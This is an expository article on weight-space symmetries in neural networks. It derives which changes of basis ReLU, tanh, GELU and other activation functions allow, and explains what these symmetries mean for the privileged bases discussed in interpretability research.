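# Weight-space symmetries and the bases they leave undetermined in neural network layers

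## What it means for a layer's basis to be undetermined

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and different weights can give exactly the same function. Some of these cases depend on the particular values of the weights, but many come from the way the layers fit together. Researchers call a change of weights that never alters the output a parameter symmetry. Such symmetries matter to anyone trying to describe what the parts of a trained network do, because a symmetry can change the parts without changing any output.

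The simplest network with an inside has one hidden layer. Each unit (or neuron) of that layer multiplies the inputs by its own incoming weights, adds a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, the activation function. The network then multiplies each unit's result by the unit's outgoing weight and adds everything up. Write the incoming weights as the rows of a matrix W₁ and the outgoing weights as the columns of a matrix W₂, leave out the biases, and the network computes

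f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x).

A common choice for σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero.

Different weight settings can give a network the same function. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a map φ on weight settings such that θ and φ(θ) give the same output for every θ and every input x. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also surveys looser definitions, which require only that the training loss stay the same or that the outputs agree on some of the data.

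### Two units, with and without a ReLU

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Let W₁ be the identity matrix I, so that unit 1 receives x₁ and unit 2 receives x₂, and let W₂ = (1, 1). With no activation function, the output is x₁ + x₂.

For each input, the hidden layer produces two numbers, the coordinates of a point in a plane. A basis is a choice of axes for the plane, and in the neuron basis each axis corresponds to one hidden unit. Other axes describe the same points equally well. Multiplying the coordinates by an invertible matrix, one that another matrix can undo, converts them from one set of axes to another. One such matrix is the 45-degree rotation R, with rows (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. Its transpose Rᵀ rotates back, so RᵀR = I.

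Replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ leaves the output unchanged, because W₂RᵀRW₁x = W₂W₁x. The hidden units, however, compute different things. Unit 1 now computes (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and has outgoing weight 0, while unit 2 computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and has outgoing weight √2. Both units contributed to the output in the original network, but only unit 2 does in the new one.

The two networks are no longer equivalent if the hidden layer has a ReLU. For the input (1, −1), the units in the original network receive 1 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 1 and 0, and the output is 1. In the rotated network, the units receive √2 and 0, the ReLU leaves both unchanged, and the outgoing weights 0 and √2 give an output of 0. Rᵀ no longer undoes R because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately between them. The networks disagree whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and agree otherwise.

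A larger network might repair the damage in its later layers. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a convolutional network that classified the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the activation function, froze that layer, retrained the rest, and repeated this for each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

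Some changes to the weights do preserve the output of a ReLU network. Swapping the two units gives W₁ the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and leaves W₂ as (1, 1). Doubling the incoming weights of the new first unit and halving its outgoing weight then gives W₁ the rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) and makes W₂ equal to (½, 1). On the input (1, −1), the units receive −2 and 1, the ReLU gives 0 and 1, and the output is 1. On (3, 2), they receive 4 and 3, and the output is 2 + 3 = 5. Both outputs match the original network's. Swapping works because σ applies the same function to every coordinate, and rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. A negative factor fails because using −2 and −½ in place of 2 and ½ changes the output on (1, −1) from 1 to 0.

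A layer's units can be reordered whenever they all use the same activation function, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that rescaling fails for functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

### Groups, orbits and "identifiable up to"

The symmetries of a layer form a group because applying one after another gives a symmetry, and the inverse of each is also a symmetry. The invertible n-by-n matrices form the group GL(n). Its subgroup O(n) consists of the rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths. A hidden layer with no activation function admits all of GL(n), since M⁻¹ after the layer cancels any invertible M before it. A ReLU layer admits only a small subset of GL(n).

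The orbit of a weight setting is the set of settings reached by applying every change in a group to it. In the two-unit example without activation, the orbit has four dimensions, one for each entry of a 2-by-2 matrix. With the ReLU, reordering and rescaling give an orbit with two separate pieces, one for each ordering, and each piece has two dimensions, one for each unit's scale. A layer of n units has n! orderings and n independent scale factors.

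An invariant is a quantity that has the same value everywhere on an orbit. In the linear version of the example, the product W₂W₁ is invariant and equals (1, 1) before and after the rotation. In the ReLU version, individual weights can change, but the length of a unit's incoming weight vector times its outgoing weight is invariant. For the doubled unit this product is 2 × ½ = 1, the same as before the doubling. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) builds an exact test on this product. The test sums the product over all units that switch on or off along the same line (or, with more inputs, the same hyperplane). These sums, together with a leftover linear term, determine whether two ReLU networks with one hidden layer belong to the same orbit. The orbits in this paper also contain networks of different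 widths.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the observable behaviour of a model determines it. In a network with interchangeable units, the weights are never identifiable outright, but they may be identifiable up to order and positive scale. This means that any two settings with the same function differ only by reordering and positive rescaling. Proving this requires showing that the orbit is the whole fibre, the set of all weight settings that compute the function, which is a stronger claim than a list of symmetries. The claim is false for some networks. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) prove in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that any architecture with no layer narrower than the input has settings with only these two symmetries, and they also describe ways in which hidden ones arise.

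Spare units add further freedom. Adding a third unit to the ReLU example, with arbitrary incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 0, leaves the function unchanged but gives the hidden layer activity that does not affect the output. Theiss and colleagues show how large this effect can be, using networks that compute XOR (the output is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1). A standard way to summarize a hidden layer is to record how similar its activity is for each pair of inputs. Networks with spare units that computed the same function could have nearly uncorrelated summaries, while networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones.

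Questions of this kind go back at least to Robert Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 paper *On the Algebraic Structure of Feedforward Network Weight Spaces*, which Zhao and colleagues credit for the permutation symmetry. Hecht-Nielsen also asked whether the known symmetries were the only ones. In a layer of tanh units, flipping the signs of all weights into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged. Reed and Marks (1999), in their textbook *Neural Smithing*, count 2ᴴ·H! equivalent weight settings for a layer of H such units, or about 3.7 billion for ten units. They also report Sussmann's result that there are no other symmetries in a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, provided that no unit is removable. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, worked out the group that the permutations and sign flips form. The 1990 paper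 is still a standard reference for people who use trained networks as data, such as Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*.

A similar freedom to rotate arose earlier in factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many measured variables, such as school test scores, by a few unobserved factors. An analyst can rotate the factors and adjust the coefficients to match without changing the fit, so the data do not determine which factors are the real ones. The notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) compares this "rotation problem" with a linear network, where the algebra is the same as for R and Rᵀ above.

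### Claims about units and privileged bases

The statement "unit 1 detects x₁" is a claim about a coordinate. In the linear version of the example, it is true of one network and false of another that behaves identically. Brown and colleagues conclude more generally that a single neuron in such a layer could represent any feature. With a ReLU, the label "unit 1" and the size of the unit's response are still arbitrary. But the statement "some unit is active exactly when x₁ is positive" stays true under every reordering and positive rescaling, so it is at least a candidate for a fact about the network.

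*Symmetries of Neural Networks* makes the sceptical argument that even if someone finds that unit 37 represents a particular grandmother's face, there may be equivalent networks in which no single unit does. The finding would then be luck, a result of where the optimizer started. This is right for a linear layer. For a nonlinear layer, it depends on how much freedom to rotate the basis remains once the activation function is applied, and the page presents its expectation of a continuous freedom there as a hunch. In the two-unit ReLU network, the 45-degree rotation changes the function the network computes.

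The usual term for this distinction, "privileged basis", comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) analyses the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Each transformer layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, by a linear map and adds its output to it. The paper observes that one could rotate this vector, along with all the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behaviour, and concludes that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

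*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest definition. A representation has a non-privileged basis if only linear operations surround it, so that applying an invertible matrix M before it and M⁻¹ after it leaves the output unchanged. It has a privileged basis if something about the network makes the default axes special, such as an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. A transformer's token embeddings, residual stream and attention vectors therefore have non-privileged bases, while the hidden activations of its MLP layers (the layers with an activation function, like the one in the example) have privileged ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis. It calls such a basis a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, though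 having one doesn't guarantee that the neuron is.

### What the function fixes, what training fixes, what a person can interpret

The term "privileged" has more than one sense. The discussion so far has covered what the function fixes, which is a matter of algebra because a change of basis either preserves every output or does not. Training can separately favour certain axes, even where the function would be the same in any others.

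The residual stream is the clearest case. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why a few of its coordinates take extremely large values. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should spread over many coordinates. In a model with 200 million parameters, they found 20 to 60 of these outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer. They then trained a version whose normalization step (the rescaling of the vector before each layer) works identically in every rotated basis, and the outliers remained. Rotating that whole model at random barely changed its loss, so the large activations were aligned with particular axes even though the model's function did not depend on the choice of rotated basis.

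After ruling out other explanations, the authors provisionally blamed their optimizer, Adam, which divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. A two-coordinate example shows how this favours an axis. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). Adam's first step has practically the same size in both coordinates, so apart from its sign it points along (1, 1). In axes turned by R, the same gradient is (√2, 2√2). Adam again takes equal steps along both axes, but turned back into the old coordinates this step points along (1, 0). Plain gradient descent follows (3, 1) either way. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) proves that, for convolutional layers, stochastic gradient descent reaches the same kernels in every orthonormal basis, even with momentum and weight decay. Adam's steps stop depending on the basis only when the gradients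 are far smaller than a small constant in its formula.

Activation functions can also affect the representations a layer learns during training. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that trained representations tend to line up with the axes that the activation function singles out, even when these are not the standard ones.

A privileged basis does not make a layer's units understandable. *Softmax Linear Units* first examined ordinary transformers, whose MLP layers have a privileged basis by definition. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for only 35% of the neurons. Changing the activation function raised the share to 60%, but the gain was smaller in the largest model, and there were signs that the change had hidden other features. Many of the remaining neurons respond to several unrelated things. The paper gives the example of a neuron that responds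 to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. A possible reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, keep apart two claims about axes: that the same ones recur in independently trained systems, and that they carry content a person can name. They tested both on 12 language models by rotating the hidden representations and measuring how well single axes still matched a target. When the targets were units of other models, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that went the same way in every pair. Single axes also matched grammatical and word-meaning features better before rotation than after. But the best rotation they could find did better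 than the original axes on both counts, so the models' own units are a better place to look than random directions, and not the best one.

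## Working out which changes of basis an activation function allows

In the two-unit ReLU network, swapping the units and doubling one of them left the output alone, but rotating them by 45 degrees did not. The difference is whether some matrix after the ReLU can undo the matrix before it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, turned this into a definition that applies to any activation function σ. For a layer of n units, the intertwiner group of σ consists of every invertible n-by-n matrix A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

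σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

Here the activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately, and applying the matrix A before σ has the same effect as applying the matrix B after it. A and B can differ. For example, if σ squares its input, tripling a unit's input multiplies its output by nine, so a 3 in A becomes a 9 in B.

These matrices form a group. If A₁ goes with B₁ and A₂ with B₂, then σ(A₁A₂x) = B₁σ(A₂x) = B₁B₂σ(x), so A₁A₂ goes with B₁B₂. Likewise, A₁⁻¹ goes with B₁⁻¹.

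The definition also gives a formula for B. Let eⱼ be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Substituting each of e₁, …, eₙ into the definition and writing the results as columns gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), where σ acts on every entry of a matrix. So B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹ whenever σ(I) is invertible, which holds if σ(1) differs from both σ(0) and −(n − 1)σ(0). For ReLU, σ(I) = I, so B is A with its negative entries set to zero.

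### Absorbing the matrix into the weights

Take a network W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ and a matrix A from the group. Replace W₁ with AW₁, b₁ with Ab₁, and W₂ with W₂B⁻¹. The hidden layer now computes σ(A(W₁x + b₁)), which equals Bσ(W₁x + b₁), and the B⁻¹ in the next layer's weights cancels the B.

The swap and doubling from the two-unit example correspond to the matrix A with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0). W₁ was the identity, so it becomes A. For ReLU, B = A, and A⁻¹ has rows (0, 1) and (½, 0). The outgoing weights (1, 1) become (1, 1)A⁻¹ = (½, 1), as before.

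In a deeper network, each hidden layer i can have its own matrix Aᵢ with its own partner Bᵢ. The layer's weights Wᵢ become AᵢWᵢBᵢ₋₁⁻¹ and its bias bᵢ becomes Aᵢbᵢ. The factor Bᵢ₋₁⁻¹ undoes the change made one layer earlier, and Aᵢ makes a new one. The first layer has no earlier change to undo, and the output layer, which has no activation function, makes no new one. Godfrey and colleagues prove by induction on depth that the network's output stays the same for every input. The changes do multiply the activity of hidden layer i by Bᵢ.

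*Relative Representations* (2024) offers this last fact as a theoretical explanation of why networks trained from different starting points have similarly structured representations. The explanation is incomplete because the result relates networks in the same orbit but does not show that two training runs end in the same orbit.

### Deriving the group for ReLU

Suppose A and B are invertible and ReLU(Ax) = B·ReLU(x) for every x. Let aᵢⱼ be the entry of A in row i and column j, which multiplies old unit j's input in the sum that forms new unit i's input. We can find the form of A by substituting a few well-chosen values of x into the equation.

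When x = eⱼ, the right-hand side is column j of B, because ReLU leaves eⱼ unchanged. The left-hand side is column j of A with any negative entries set to zero. Since this holds for every j, B is A with its negative entries replaced by zeros.

Next, take x = −eⱼ. ReLU turns this into the zero vector, so the right-hand side is zero. Row i of the left-hand side is max(0, −aᵢⱼ), which is zero only if aᵢⱼ is not negative. So A has no negative entries, and B = A.

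Now take x = eⱼ − c·eₖ, where j and k are different and c is positive. ReLU keeps the 1 and removes the −c, so the right-hand side is column j of A. Row i of the equation is

max(0, aᵢⱼ − c·aᵢₖ) = aᵢⱼ.

If aᵢⱼ is positive, this forces aᵢₖ to be 0, so each row of A has at most one nonzero entry. Because A is invertible, it has no row of zeros, and no two rows have their nonzero entries in the same column. Every new unit is therefore one old unit multiplied by a positive number. This means A = PD, where P is a permutation matrix (it reorders coordinates) and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Conversely, every such matrix belongs to the group, since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c.

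The 45-degree rotation fails the test with −eⱼ because one of its entries is −1/√2. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) passes that test because it has no negative entries, but it fails the next one. It sends (1, −1) to (0, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the matrix leaves unchanged. Mixing two units' inputs differs from mixing their outputs because a negative input changes the sum if the mixing comes before ReLU, but ReLU sets it to zero if the mixing comes after.

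### Reducing the problem to one unit

Godfrey and colleagues get the same form by calculus, and their argument covers almost any activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. They assume that σ is not constant, that its graph is not a straight line, and that it has a derivative everywhere except at finitely many points. Differentiating row i of σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) with respect to xⱼ gives

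aᵢⱼ·σ′(aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ) = bᵢⱼ·σ′(xⱼ).

Choose a j for which aᵢⱼ is not zero, and fix xⱼ at a value where σ′ is not zero, so that the right-hand side is constant. If row i had another nonzero entry aᵢₖ, varying xₖ would move the sum on the left through all the real numbers, so σ′ would be constant and the graph of σ would be a straight line. So each row again has only one nonzero entry, and A is a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix.

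The possible diagonal entries of D are the numbers a for which there is a number b such that σ(ax) = bσ(x) for every x. Each unit can have a different entry. To find the group for a new activation function, one only has to solve this equation.

### What the ReLU group keeps fixed

A coordinate ray is the half-line from the origin along the positive side of one unit's axis, where only that unit is active. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the ReLU group is exactly the set of invertible matrices that map the set of coordinate rays to itself. A permutation times a positive diagonal matrix does this because it rescales and permutes the rays. Conversely, if an invertible matrix sends every coordinate ray to a coordinate ray, each of its columns is a positive multiple of some eᵢ. Invertibility makes these eᵢ all different, so the matrix is a permutation times a positive diagonal matrix.

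The theorem also applies to any other finite set of rays that the ReLU group maps to itself. Every ray in such a set lies along a coordinate axis, on either the positive or the negative side. For example, the set cannot contain the ray through (1, 1), because the group can multiply the second coordinate by 2, 3, 4 and so on, giving a different ray each time. Multiplying by 3 turns the direction "equal parts of unit 1 and unit 2" in one network into "one part unit 1 to three parts unit 2" in an equivalent network.

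The group therefore preserves a ReLU unit's direction and sign, but not its index or scale. It never maps a positive ray to a negative one, so a unit that is active when x₁ is positive cannot become one that is active when x₁ is negative.

Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the theorem might justify the common practice of interpreting individual units instead of mixtures of them. The theorem supports only a weaker claim, because it concerns changes of basis that work for all weights. Particular weights can allow more changes, including sign reversals.

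### The group for common activation functions

Godfrey and colleagues derived the group for the identity, ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, Gaussian and power functions. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2024), in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, used the same method for tanh and sine. In the table, P is any permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix.

| Activation function | Allowed A | Matching B | Reason |
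|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: x | any matrix in GL(n) | A | σ(Ax) is simply Ax |
| ReLU: max(0, x) | PD, positive entries in D | A | With a negative a, x = −1 gives a positive left-hand side and zero on the right |
| Leaky ReLU: x if x ≥ 0, otherwise sx, with 0 < s < 1 | PD, positive entries in D | A | A negative a would have to equal s²a |
| Sigmoid: 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | P | A | x = 0 forces b = 1, and the sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so a = 1 |
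| Tanh | PD, entries of D are 1 or −1 | A | tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), and any other a changes the steepness but not the limits |
| Sine: sin(ωx) | PD, entries of D are 1 or −1 | A | sin(−x) = −sin(x), and any other a changes the frequency |
| Gaussian: e^(−x²/2), up to a constant factor | PD, entries of D are 1 or −1 | P | The curve is symmetric about zero, and any other a changes its width |
| Power: xᵈ, for a whole number d ≥ 2 | PD, nonzero entries in D | PDᵈ | (ax)ᵈ = aᵈxᵈ |

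The matching B determines how to adjust the next layer. For a tanh unit, reversing the signs of the incoming weights requires reversing the signs of the outgoing weights too. For a Gaussian unit, the outgoing weights stay the same because the reversal does not change the unit's activity.

The group for leaky ReLU changes abruptly when s, the slope for negative inputs, reaches 1. At s = 0.999 the group is the same as for ordinary ReLU, although the layer is nearly linear and a rotation would change its output only slightly. At s = 1 the activation is the identity, and the group is all of GL(n). Godfrey and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with several slopes, and its accuracy fell from 89.4% at s = 0.1 to 73.0% at s = 0.9 and 41.8% at s = 1.

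For sine, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues require that ω is not a multiple of π. Otherwise sin(ω) = 0, so every entry of σ(I) is zero and the formula for B fails. This restriction comes from testing at the points eⱼ. Testing at t·eⱼ instead, for some t with sin(ωt) ≠ 0, gives the same group without the restriction.

They needed these groups to build networks that take other networks' weights as input. In one task, each input was the weights of a small sine network that stored one picture of a piece of clothing, and the goal was to identify the kind of clothing. Their model, which respects both reorderings and sign flips, was right 80.8% of the time. The comparison models respected reorderings at most. The best of them scored 68.9% in the main comparison and 74.8% with extra engineering. Without that engineering, training on sign-flipped copies of the data raised the best score to 72.0%. The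 models differ in other ways too, so the sign flips may not account for the whole gap.

### Counting the biases

According to the table, a sigmoid layer allows only reorderings. This is an undercount, because a sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). A unit with input z and outgoing weight v contributes vσ(z) to the next layer, and

vσ(z) = v − vσ(−z).

For a logistic sigmoid unit with outgoing weight v, one can reverse the signs of the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, then add v to the next layer's bias, without changing the network's output. For example, suppose the unit's pre-activation is z = 2 and v = 3. The unit originally contributes 3 × 0.881 = 2.64. After the change it contributes −3 × 0.119 = −0.36, and the extra 3 in the bias brings the total back to 2.64.

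The condition σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) misses the sigmoid's sign-flip symmetry, σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), because it allows multiplication after the activation function but no added constant. The flips still belong in the count, as a comparison with tanh shows. Since σ(z) = ½ + ½tanh(z/2), halving weights and adjusting biases turns a sigmoid network into an equivalent tanh network, so each sigmoid layer has as many sign flips as the matching tanh layer.

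With biases, the condition becomes σ(Ax + c) = Bσ(x) + d, where c and d are constant vectors. The calculus argument still works, because d disappears when we differentiate and c only shifts the point where σ′ is evaluated. A is still a permutation times a diagonal matrix, and the one-unit condition becomes σ(ax + c) = bσ(x) + d.

This adds nothing for ReLU, because the corner of the graph has to stay at zero, but it adds a good deal for sine. Kozyra and Bronstein point out that sin(π − z) = sin(z), so changing a unit's weights w and bias b to −w and π − b leaves even its activity unchanged. Adding 2π to the bias also leaves it unchanged.

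ReLU6, a ReLU that stops rising at 6, also has a symmetry once shifts are allowed. Reflecting its input about 3 gives ReLU6(6 − z) = 6 − ReLU6(z), so a unit's sign can be flipped if the biases are shifted to compensate. Comparing only σ(z) with σ(−z) would miss this symmetry.

### Symmetries that involve several units

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, give a broader definition that lets several units take part at once. An affine symmetry of σ is a finite list of triples of numbers (αₛ, βₛ, γₛ) and a constant ζ such that

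Σₛ αₛσ(βₛt + γₛ) = ζ for every t.

They also require that no smaller part of the list has such a dependence. The left-hand side is a small network with one unit for each triple and a constant output. Rearranging the equation shows how to replace some units with others, and the next layer's bias absorbs ζ. The sign flip corresponds to the equation tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0 for tanh and σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1 for the sigmoid.

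Their main example of something more complicated is the clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), which satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1).

For example, at t = 0.75 the right-hand side is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. Two units can therefore replace one, two more can replace one of those, and so on, which gives infinitely many networks with the same function. The intertwiner group of the clipped ReLU contains only permutations. It does not include these replacements because it only relates layers with the same number of units.

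An ordinary ReLU satisfies a slightly different equation, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Flipping the sign of a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias leaves a remainder that depends on the input, so no bias can absorb it. Vlačić and Bölcskei's theory does not cover equations whose right-hand side is a sloping line, but Theiss and colleagues include them.

Theiss and colleagues split each activation function into an even part, which is the same for z and −z, and an odd part, which changes sign. They use these parts to classify the 21 scalar activation functions in the JAX library. Sigmoid and tanh have a constant even part, so flipping a unit adds at most a constant. ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU, SiLU and softplus have a linear odd part, so flipping a unit adds a linear term. Five functions, including ELU and Mish, have neither property. An earlier classification in *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) includes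 the sum of a sigmoid and a softplus, which also has neither property because the softplus makes the even part non-constant and the sigmoid makes the odd part nonlinear.

Linear remainders from several units can cancel. Theiss and colleagues give the example of three ReLU units that together draw a tent:

ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

This function is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Reversing the signs of all three incoming weights and biases leaves the remainders x + 1, −2x and x − 1, which add up to zero. The reversed network therefore computes the same function, although each unit is now active on the opposite side of its corner. No reordering or positive rescaling connects the two networks, and neither could use fewer units, since the function's graph has three corners and each unit can make only one. The cancellation depends on the outgoing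 weights 1, −2 and 1, so this sign reversal is not a symmetry of every ReLU layer.

### GELU and SiLU

GELU and SiLU are smooth functions shaped much like ReLU. GELU(x) is xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is less than x. SiLU(x) is x times the sigmoid of x.

Suppose GELU(ax) = b·GELU(x) for every x. Dividing by x gives aΦ(ax) = bΦ(x). As x approaches 0, both Φ(ax) and Φ(x) approach ½, so a = b. Then Φ(ax) = Φ(x) for every x, and because Φ always increases, a = 1. The same argument works for SiLU with the sigmoid in place of Φ. Both functions therefore allow reordering but not rescaling.

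Biases do not change this result. Both functions approach 0 on the left and grow without limit on the right, so a and b cannot be negative and no constant can be added to the output. Both also have a minimum just below zero. Changing the input does not affect this minimum, but multiplying the output by b scales it, so b must be 1. The growth on the right then requires a = 1 and c = 0.

GELU still comes close to allowing rescaling when inputs are large. Doubling an input of 4 almost exactly doubles the output, but doubling an input of 1 raises the output from 0.84 to 1.95, when exact doubling would give 1.68. Godfrey and colleagues measured the root-mean-square difference between GELU(λX) and λ·GELU(X) over standard normal inputs X. For large λ, this error is about 0.127λ, or a fifth of the root-mean-square size of λ·GELU(X), so treating a GELU layer as freely rescalable is a rough approximation.

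### Other parts of the network

Any other operation between the two weight matrices also affects which changes of basis are possible. Max-pooling, for instance, keeps only a unit's largest activity in each small region of an image. Reordering units or rescaling them by positive factors has the same effect before pooling as after it, but flipping their signs does not, because the largest of the negated values is the negative of the smallest original value. A tanh layer followed by max-pooling therefore loses its sign-flip symmetry.

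Godfrey and colleagues conclude that batch normalization gives each unit in a ReLU layer a second positive scale factor. Batch normalization standardizes each unit's input over a batch of examples, then multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Standardization cancels any positive rescaling of a unit's incoming weights, so nothing later needs to change. Separately, in a ReLU network, one can multiply a unit's gain and bias by the same positive number and divide its outgoing weights by that number.

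Residual connections restrict the allowed changes of basis. They add a block's input to its output, which requires both vectors to use the same axes. If one term of the sum is multiplied by A₁ and the other by A₂, a single matrix can undo both only when A₁ = A₂. All layers joined by residual connections must therefore share one ordering of units and one set of scales, but layers inside a block can have their own.

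The definition also extends to functions that do not act on each coordinate separately. Zhao and colleagues include radial activation functions, which multiply the whole hidden vector by a factor that depends only on its length. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so applying one before the activation gives the same result as applying it after. A layer with a radial activation therefore allows all of O(n) and has no preferred axes, even though it is nonlinear.

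### How much freedom remains in a layer of 512 units

A layer of 512 units with no activation function allows any invertible 512-by-512 matrix, which has 512² = 262,144 continuous degrees of freedom. A ReLU layer of the same width has 512 continuous degrees of freedom, one scale for each unit, and 512! orderings of the units. A tanh layer has no continuous freedom, but it has 2⁵¹² sign patterns for each ordering. A GELU layer has only the orderings.

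Although 512! has 1,167 digits, that many orderings falls far short of making up for the missing continuous freedom. Specifying one of them takes about 3,875 bits, roughly the space needed for 121 ordinary 32-bit numbers. Godfrey and colleagues make a similar comparison by counting the matrices on a grid of finite precision. They find that, on a fine enough grid, the ReLU group is smaller even than the set of rank-one matrices, the simplest nonzero matrices, which has 1,023 degrees of freedom at this width.

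### The rotation-penalty experiment

Godfrey and colleagues checked the theory on a small five-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) to about 87% accuracy. They left out batch normalization to keep the network close to the theory. They then chose a layer and multiplied its weights and biases, which act just before the activation function, by a matrix A. The matrix mixed the layer's channels, the convolutional counterpart of units, the same way at every position in the image.

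In one version of the experiment, A came from the ReLU group and combined a random reordering with random positive scale factors from a lognormal distribution. In the other, A was a random orthogonal matrix. The researchers froze the network up to and including the changed layer and retrained the rest, much as Brown and colleagues did later. They retrained for another 50 epochs and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They called the resulting loss of validation accuracy the rotation penalty.

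The penalties were significantly smaller for matrices from the ReLU group than for orthogonal ones. For the ReLU group, weights with the original accuracy provably exist, so the experiment tested whether ordinary training could find weights that work about as well. For the orthogonal matrices, changing only the next layer's weights could not correct the effect for every input, and the larger penalties indicate that retraining all the later layers did not fully correct it either.

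## Layers joined with no nonlinearity between them

If no activation function separates two weight matrices, every invertible matrix G gives another pair with the same product:

W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁).

Biases add to this freedom. Besides multiplying the hidden bias b₁ by G, one can add any vector c to it and subtract W₂c from the output bias b₂:

W₂(W₁x + b₁ + c) + (b₂ − W₂c) = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

For a layer of n units, this shift adds n degrees of freedom to the n² in G. A linear hidden layer therefore has neither fixed axes nor a fixed zero point. An activity of zero has no special meaning there, unlike in a ReLU layer, where a unit switches off at zero.

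### A unit that matters in only one of two equivalent networks

Let W₁ = I and W₂ = (3, 1), so the output is 3x₁ + x₂. Deleting unit 2, by setting its activity to zero, removes the x₂ term and leaves 3x₁.

Now let G have rows (3, 1) and (0, 1). Its inverse has rows (⅓, −⅓) and (0, 1). The incoming weights become GW₁ = G, and the outgoing weights become (3, 1)G⁻¹ = (1, 0). Unit 1 now computes 3x₁ + x₂, which is the output. Unit 2 still computes x₂, but its outgoing weight is now 0, so deleting it does not change the output.

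The two networks compute the same function, so whether unit 2 matters depends on the choice of coordinates. Unit 2 has the same incoming weights and the same activity in both networks, but the networks differ in how much of x₂ reaches the output through unit 1.

The size of the effect of deleting a unit is arbitrary too. Suppose unit 1 computes −97x₁ + 51x₂, unit 2 computes 100x₁ − 50x₂, and both outgoing weights are 1. The output is again 3x₁ + x₂, but deleting unit 2 now changes it by 100x₁ − 50x₂.

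### When invertible matrices reach every factorization

The identity at the start of this section shows that every G preserves the product. The converse, that every pair of matrices with the same product comes from some G, holds if W₁ has full row rank and W₂ has full column rank. This means that no unit's incoming weights are a linear combination of the other units' incoming weights, and the same is true of the outgoing weights.

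Suppose W₁ and W₂ satisfy this condition, and V₁ and V₂ are matrices of the same shapes with V₂V₁ = W₂W₁ = M.

1. M has rank n, because W₁ can produce every hidden vector and W₂ sends different hidden vectors to different outputs.
2. Each row of M is a combination of the rows of W₁, so the row space of M (the set of all combinations of its rows) lies inside the row space of W₁. Both have n dimensions, so they are equal. The same argument applies to V₁, which has only n rows.
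3. The rows of W₁ and the rows of V₁ are therefore two bases of one space, and exactly one invertible matrix G satisfies V₁ = GW₁.
4. Substituting this into V₂V₁ = W₂W₁ gives V₂GW₁ = W₂W₁. Because W₁ has full row rank, it has a right inverse, W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)⁻¹. Multiplying both sides by this on the right gives V₂G = W₂, so V₂ = W₂G⁻¹.

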